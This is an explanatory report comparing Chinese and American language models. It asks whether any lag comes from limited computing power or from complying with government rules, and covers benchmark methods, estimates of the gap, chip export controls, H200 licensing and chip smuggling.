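# Will Chinese language models stay behind, and would the cause be scarce computing power or compliance with government rules?

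## The two scenarios and the background to them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code, answers questions and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text instead of writing its rules by hand. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the strongest models, and the best American ones have been ahead so far. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put China's top models several months or more behind.

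Whether Chinese language models will stay behind is a forecast that can be checked later if its terms are clear. On a set future date, the best model from any Chinese developer and the best from any American developer would be given the same broad set of tests. The gap would be the number of months since an American model first reached the Chinese model's current level. A useful forecast also explains the cause of the gap, because what would change the gap depends on its cause. More chips would help a developer that is short of them, but not one whose models are weak because they must comply with government rules.

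### Who builds the models

In the United States, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier, meaning the strongest models at a given time. Many more companies compete in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm. The table lists five of the main Chinese developers alongside their American counterparts.

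| Developer | Country | Background | Flagship in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer | V4-Pro (August), with a newer V4.1-Flash (October) |
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen4-Max (November) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM-5.4 (November) |
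| ByteDance | China | Company behind TikTok | Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (June, upgraded in September) |
| Anthropic | US | AI company | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | US | AI company | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | US | Search and cloud company | Gemini 4 |

DeepSeek has released a new version or update every month or two since August. Moonshot's flagship is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Alibaba released the weights of earlier flagships but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Z.ai has made its newest model available through a subscription for programmers (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). Only ByteDance is running late. It planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August but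 still had not done so more than three months later, according to *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, a December article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).

### The compute scenario and the compliance scenario

Both explanations had appeared by the spring of 2023. *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that Chinese models would continue to trail, either because computing power was short or "by design to comply with government guidelines". The writer saw only one other possible outcome, in which a Chinese company would release a powerful model and the government would shut it down after it produced something politically forbidden. At about the same time, The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023) identified political demands as the main obstacle in the short term and hardware as the main obstacle in the medium term.

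The shutdown has not happened. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and became famous worldwide within days. Four weeks later its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting of technology executives with Xi Jinping, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That leaves scarce computing power and compliance with government rules as the two explanations for weakness in Chinese models.

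The *compute scenario* is the forecast that Chinese models will stay weaker because their developers have too few advanced chips. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. The forecast holds only if Chinese developers have markedly fewer or worse chips than American developers, the shortage makes their models less capable, and better methods don't make up the difference.

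Chan attributes the shortage to US export controls and a lack of capital, and thinks start-ups feel it most. The mix of causes differs by company, which matters because lifting the controls would not fix a lack of capital. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance's management considered raising capital spending to $70 billion in 2026. That is not far below the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. For ByteDance, at least, access to chips is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

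The LessWrong essay made a strong form of the compute argument: the best chips then on legal sale in China would be adequate for models about the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but would put a hard limit on models much larger than those of the time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports 2.4 trillion for Qwen4-Max and 3 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Parameter counts are a poor guide to the computing required, because many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Even so, any hard limit was not near the size of GPT-3. Some readers had objected in the essay's comments that China could compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, and that its companies could rent data centres abroad. This leaves a weaker claim, that having fewer chips slows progress.

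The *compliance scenario* is the forecast that Chinese models will stay weaker because developers build them to satisfy government guidelines. People mean two different things by this, and evidence for one has very little bearing on the other.

If content rules are the cause, the duty to keep forbidden material out of a model's answers reduces the model's general ability or delays its release. The China Project argued that work on "political alignment" takes engineers away from tool use, image understanding and multi-step problems. The LessWrong writer argued more bluntly that nobody can guarantee a powerful model will never touch a given topic, so a company that has to give such a guarantee must offer a weak model. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, also made China's future in AI depend on censorship. The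 same newspaper's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* argued the opposite, on the grounds that the companies concerned had spent years controlling content on search engines and social media, and many were handing the new work to contractors who had done the earlier work.

The best-documented effect of complying with government rules is on how models answer political questions. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 such questions and found that the Chinese ones refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers, with smaller differences on less sensitive prompts. This is not enough to support the compliance scenario, which requires models to be worse at unrelated tasks such as programming, because a model can be evasive about Tiananmen and still program very well.

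On the state-priorities reading, Chinese models lag because the government wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices more than it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work), and developers follow those priorities instead of pursuing the frontier. Censorship plays no part in this explanation. Chan describes Chinese policy in similar terms but adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk of reaching AGI. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's AI division Seed, said in December 2026 that the company was pursuing the upper limit of intelligence and that its next model would be significantly larger. Zhu also conceded a fairly clear gap to OpenAI and Anthropic, but ByteDance is spending heavily to close it, so its lag is not a choice.

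The state-priorities reading therefore seems to explain poorly what the leading developers are trying to do. It may better explain the industry as a whole, but there the compute scenario offers a competing explanation. Chan lists limited access to chips and capital among the reasons Chinese companies turned to efficiency and applications. To that extent, the shortage can explain their modest ambitions without any government guideline.

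Imagining each constraint removed in turn helps to separate the causes. Under the compute scenario, the gap would shrink if Chinese developers could buy any chip they liked while every content rule stayed in force. Removing the content rules without changing the chip supply would shrink the gap only if the rules had been reducing the models' general ability or delaying their development. Both causes could be at work, in which case the question is how much each contributes.

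There may also be no lasting gap to explain. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In October K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. In November Qwen4-Max outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with a wide gap but compatible with a short one, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced the models that Moonshot and Alibaba overtook. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders on every measure, and that different companies will lead in different fields, as ByteDance has done in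 video. The American lead on a broad set of tests would then persist but matter less.

### How developers make a model, and where chips and rules enter

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge. The developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and has the network repeatedly guess the next word or piece of a word, adjusting the parameters slightly after each guess. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. To comply with government rules, a developer can filter out forbidden material before training, or train on everything and correct the model's behaviour later. The China Project considered filtering riskier, because users will raise forbidden topics anyway and a model that has never met them may respond unpredictably.

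Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers and then often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers everywhere use this method to steer models away from hateful language, and Chinese developers can also use it to steer them away from political subjects. Post-training takes few chips compared with pre-training, but it takes a lot of staff time.

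Reinforcement learning can also build skill, and this use takes far more computing power. The developer sets problems with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Content rules have little effect on this training, since program bugs are not political.

Recent Chinese releases show how much a developer can gain from post-training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further post-training Kimi K3, and Franzen reports particularly large improvements in tasks that require repeated coding, debugging and revision. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, its flagship of August 2026, on the same base as GLM-5.2 and relied mainly on more post-training, according to the TMTPost article *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. A developer without the chips for a bigger pre-training run can therefore still improve its model for a while.

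All of these steps also require experiments, which published training figures often leave out. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its December 2024 model, V3, or about $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. CSIS quotes the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the final run a very unhelpful basis for estimating a model's actual cost. A chip shortage can hold a developer back by preventing it from running some of these experiments.

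Once the model is ready, the developer runs it for users, a stage called inference. Every answer takes computing power, and a popular model can exhaust its developer's supply. Within days of Moonshot launching Kimi K3, requests surged, the company's computing power neared its limit, and it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, according to a news item that ran beside DoNews' *字节跳动发布Seed Audio 1.0音频创作模型* (2026). Chinese rules apply most directly at this stage because they govern services offered to the public. A company needs approval before it launches, and it can screen questions and answers with separate filters. These filters may annoy users, but they don't change the model's mathematical ability.

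### The chip controls and the rules on generative AI

On 7 October 2022, the US government, which had already restricted chipmaking equipment and the Chinese company Huawei, limited the sale of AI chips to China. The new controls covered chips above set thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. That ruled out the A100, then the best chip from the American company Nvidia, and its coming successor, the H100. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that fell below the thresholds. According to CSIS, Nvidia instead blew tiny fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. It turned the H100 into the H800 with minor re-engineering.

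Former officials told CSIS that the US government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not tighten the thresholds and block both chips until October 2023. Chinese developers could therefore buy hardware close to the world's best for a year after the controls began. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in that year, though part of that was for chips with other uses. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Controls on the most advanced chips were still in force when Chan testified in April 2026.

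In April 2023, six months after the first chip controls, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI. The draft made developers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data and for "inappropriate content" in a model's output. It built on a registry of algorithms that the CAC had set up the year before. The final rules, the Interim Measures, came out in July and took effect in August. They were milder than the draft, notably on the accuracy of output. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, companies released the first eight approved models to the public that August, led by Ernie Bot from the search company Baidu. The list of approved models later grew to 117.

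These dates weaken one piece of evidence in the original forecast. The LessWrong writer cited Ernie Bot, which early users in March 2023 judged slightly worse than GPT-3, a model almost three years old. But at that time Chinese companies could still buy A800s, and the CAC had not even published its draft rules. Baidu surely knew what officials would tolerate, so caution may have contributed. A late start is the simpler explanation for most of the gap, and companies can recover from one without better chips or looser rules.

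## How the gap is measured and how large it is

Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in July 2026 range from about six weeks to more than eight months. The estimates depend on which tests analysts choose, how they turn the results into a score and which dates they compare.

### From test results to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that an examiner can check. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare strong models, because they all score close to zero while it is very hard and close to 100% once it has become easy. Two organisations combine many benchmarks instead: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese and American models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Both draw on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that uses a table of right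 and wrong answers to estimate the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

When CAISI (2026) evaluated the April release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the simplest version of the method. Every model has a capability θ (theta), every task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves that task half the time. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Because the fit also estimates each task's difficulty, researchers can use it to compare models that took different tests.

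The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which a 400-point difference means a tenfold ratio, as in chess ratings.

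CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, at 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, so an easy test can make two very unequal models look alike.

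The factor of 14 combines results from very different subjects, and few individual tests come close to it. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were only 4.4 times V4 Pro's. One reason is that benchmarks include tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can, which brings their overall scores closer together. The formula also assumes that each model has a single level of ability across all subjects. If a model matches its rival in mathematics but is far behind in long programming tasks, its score falls in between and is inaccurate for both subjects.

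Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-5.5 reached 158 in April 2026, so the frontier had been rising by about a point a month. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch's range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159. In 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

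### From scores to months

The backward-looking lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the current Chinese level. People who say China is some number of months behind usually mean this lag, which requires no forecast. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace. If American progress speeds up, the forward-looking lag grows first.

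The two measures of the lag were far apart for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated K3's ECI at 155.5 from the first test results. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex of 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March, so the backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But on 7 April Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at about 161. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year. If that trend continued, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, about 8.6 months after Anthropic's announcement and a little over five months after K3's release.

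Release dates distort both lags because each country's best score jumps when a new model comes out instead of rising steadily. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. The first American model above that level, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had come out on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. If no better Chinese model had appeared in the next month, the lag would have grown to six months even though K2.6 had not changed. An estimate made on the day of a Chinese launch therefore makes the lag look about as small as it can. One remedy is to draw a smooth trend through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Using that method, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 6.1 months behind.

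Companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before it was announced. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their most capable models in the summer, and thinks their more thorough safety testing could add another month to the real gap. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, including ByteDance's overdue Doubao 2.2, so release dates understate the American lead only if American companies wait longer. Any time a Chinese company spends waiting for official approval would have the opposite effect, adding to the measured lag without making the model weaker.

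Another weakness of forward-looking estimates is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capability that China produces with its own chips, people and data from the capability that it derives from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one). If American companies slowed down, China would have less to derive, so today's lag is a poor guide to how long China would need by itself.

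### The estimates in date order

The table gives the main estimates of the backward-looking lag up to July 2026.

| Model or period | Measured by | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, best Chinese against best American model | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, best open-weight against best closed model | 4 months on average, 6 by a stricter rule |
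| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | IRT, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | IRT, 15 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

For each day in its long series, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

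Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. In CAISI's tests, it beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, but on long programming and security tasks it did worse than even Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. CAISI did not estimate this gap in months. It did so for V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, released the previous August. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

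The table as a whole suggests that the lag halved within a few months, but comparisons within one method give weaker support for this. CAISI's figure fell from eight months to six, but its July results no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and they add a new hacking test. On the ECI, the lag at launch was five months for K2.6 in April and about the same for K3 in July.

The figures for open-weight models are a fair proxy for China, since nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight at the time. The estimated lag depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI gets four months if an open model counts as having caught up when the data leave at least a 5% chance that it is better, and six months if its central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. Over the same period, the best closed model was on average eight points ahead, a gap that would take seven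 months to close at Moonshot's pace.

Since July, estimates of the gap have varied greatly from week to week. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote that K3 had cut open models' lag from more than a year to about four months. A Mozilla report in September also estimated the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of strong models while Chinese developers attracted little notice, and Chinese commentators began to ask whether the gap was widening again.

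Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. 佘 reports that it would cut the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime. The index has probably changed too, since Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and EconoTimes gives it 46 or 47.

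EconoTimes also reports a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, which launched only in late October and has almost no track record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a projection in late November that the lag could reach nine months. Four to six months seems the most defensible estimate for the autumn, though it relies more than is ideal on the summer's ECI result for K3.

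### Why votes and popular indices show a smaller gap

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead. The figure comes from user votes. People enter a request on a website, see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Leading models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and by the chess formula the American model would win 56 votes in 100. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points higher, the same votes would give a lead of 1.6%.

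Two models can split the vote 56 to 44 and still differ greatly on hard tasks. Both can handle most everyday requests, so voters often choose based on tone, layout or length. Someone who wants help with a letter may never notice a lag of several months, but a company that leaves a model to work on a program for hours probably will.

Percentage gaps on ordinary benchmarks show the direction of change, but nobody can convert them into months without knowing how hard the last few points are. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, put the gap at 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored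 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The Artificial Analysis index measures success at tasks, not popularity, and Chinese models still do very well on it. Kimi K3 came third in July and K3.1 Pro fourth in October. When scaling01 applied the backward-looking method to this index, K3's lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the difference. Short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, made up 58% of the index, and developers can train for these skills directly. The index's weights also don't reflect how difficult each test is or how well it separates strong models. Based on the usual relation between the two indices, K3's expected ECI score was 158.3, almost three points above its actual score, though the difference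 is within the margin of error.

scaling01 still considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness, and that seems right. A business that wants to know what it would lose by switching to a Chinese model should look there, or at the votes. Whether Chinese models are weaker across the board is a different question, and the ECI and CAISI's scale come closer to answering it.

### The dispute over whose tests to use

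Developers' own results also make the lag look short. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both at most two months old at the time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language.

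Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 were for vision or agentic work, and that none covered long documents or hacking. Such omissions can hide large gaps. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% in a test of hacking ability on which the top American models averaged 76.2%.

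Any company will advertise what its model does best, so selective reporting need not be dishonest. Self-reported scores can also be too low. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%. Anyone can also train a model towards a public test, which is probably a bigger problem than selective reporting. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

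CAISI's estimate of eight months can also be questioned. The agency belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, one of its tests. The estimate also depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, then divides each area's weight equally among its tests. V4 Pro scored within five points of Claude Opus 4.6 on six of the nine reported tests, and was ahead on four of those six. It was 14 to 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a collection of hacking challenges, and these three tests carry half the total weight of the nine. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a sample.

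CAISI replies that it committed to the overall set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. It also gave every model the same kind of agent software and the same budget, ran V4 Pro at DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, where scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. These precautions answer the charge that CAISI sought bad results or ran the Chinese models badly.

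They do not settle whether three tests deserve half the weight. The best argument for that weighting is that V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored 90% or more on four of the other six tests, a range where unequal models look alike. A low score on a private test may mean that the developer had practised on the public tests, or that the private test demands a skill the model lacks, such as staying on course through a long programming job. Either way, the weakness is real for a user who needs that skill. Evidence from outside the US government points in the same direction. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch keeps private, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, according to scaling01.

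## How much computing power Chinese developers have and where it comes from

Chinese developers probably have about a tenth as much computing power as American ones. In December 2026, Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top five American developers had, on average, the equivalent of 1.37 million Nvidia B300 chips, and the top five Chinese developers 130,000.

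The B300 is an Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation. To convert a mix of chips into B300 equivalents, researchers divide each chip's processing speed by a B300's and add up the results, so a chip that is 40% as fast counts as 0.4. Most developers don't publish how many chips they use, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose some of theirs. Pilz and Khan therefore give a wide range for the ratio, with an 80% chance that it is between 6 to 1 and 18 to 1.

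### How the method of counting changes the ratio

Other recent estimates are somewhat lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. The writer Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, starts the scenarios in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) from about 6 to 1. These figures all fall within Pilz and Khan's range, and much of the difference between them may come from what each counts.

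Chips can be counted by where they are or by who uses them. Suppose American developers use 100 chips at home, while Chinese developers use 10 at home and rent another 10 in Malaysia. The ratio is 10 to 1 by location but 5 to 1 by the user's nationality. The user's nationality matters more for a forecast about models, because a rented chip in Malaysia trains a model as well as the same chip in Beijing. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they use abroad. This comparison understates the American lead because it leaves out American companies' foreign data centres.

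Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing power a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, not what they own, because some of them mainly rent from cloud companies. A count of chips by developer misses those that other companies use to run the developer's open-weight models. For example, Moonshot needs no chips of its own when a customer runs Kimi in an American data centre. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

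The choice of hardware measure can change the ratio even more. Processing speed is how many calculations a chip does per second. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move per second between its memory and processor, and it often limits how fast a model can write an answer. The table uses rounded specifications, and those for Huawei's chip are less certain than those for Nvidia's.

| Chip | 16-bit calculations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Processing, relative to B300 | Bandwidth, relative to B300 |
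|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 40% | 60% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 3.2 | 31% | 40% |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 6% | 50% |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US government tightened its controls in October 2023. The controls limited processing speed much more strictly than memory bandwidth, so Nvidia cut the chip's speed and kept its bandwidth high. A company with 100,000 H20s is behind a rival with 100,000 B300s by 17 to 1 in processing speed but only 2 to 1 in bandwidth. Chinese developers are therefore better equipped to run models than the 10 to 1 ratio suggests, though that ratio is probably a better guide for training.

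### Licensed Nvidia chips

Chinese developers get computing power by importing American chips under licence, smuggling them, renting them abroad and buying chips made in China. One forecast was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Licensed H200s would make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's Ascend chips 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and other Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Chinese front companies. The forecast excluded rented chips.

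Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI article by Blablová and Rahman. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip yet approved for China.

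The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials previously refused licences for such chips by default. They now decide case by case if the chip is below two limits. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which for the H200 is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The second limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 has 4,800. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B300 is well over both limits.

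The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States.
- Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, though it may test a sample.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and several other countries.

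These licences cover only chips that stay in China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in another country, the presumption of refusal still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the export controls, expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

The H200 is two years old but still very useful. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven. Developers had also kept using earlier generations for frontier training for roughly four years. The institute estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match a Blackwell training cluster for about 50% more money. The extra cost would seriously handicap a start-up, but not a company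 with ByteDance's budget.

The number of H200s that have reached Chinese developers is much less certain. The forecast's 60% figure depended on Washington issuing licences and on Chinese companies being free to buy, but Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. The licences were still available in early December 2026, when Rhodium Group treated their withdrawal as a possible future step.

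### Smuggled chips

Blackwell chips such as the B300 are too powerful to qualify for a licence under the January rule, yet Chinese developers seem to have used them. The best technical evidence is in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random starting values, which depend partly on the type of chip. Training changes these values but leaves traces of them. DePue recovered the traces from the developers' published weights, then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them.

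Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. DePue confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 by repeating the process on real Blackwell hardware.

The match identifies the hardware that created the starting values. A developer could create them on one Blackwell machine and train the model on other hardware, though that would be odd. The method also cannot show how many chips a company used or where they were. A Chinese developer could have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, so the finding alone is not evidence of smuggling. The method does not cover closed models such as Qwen4-Max.

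Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a third country, where the chips are legal, and then send them on to China. In the most prominent current case, US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell these firms anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

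The department acted because of a "significant risk" that the firms would divert chips, but made no finding that they had done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), and investigations continue in the United States and Singapore (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If so, weak enforcement left this route open for months longer than the rules required.

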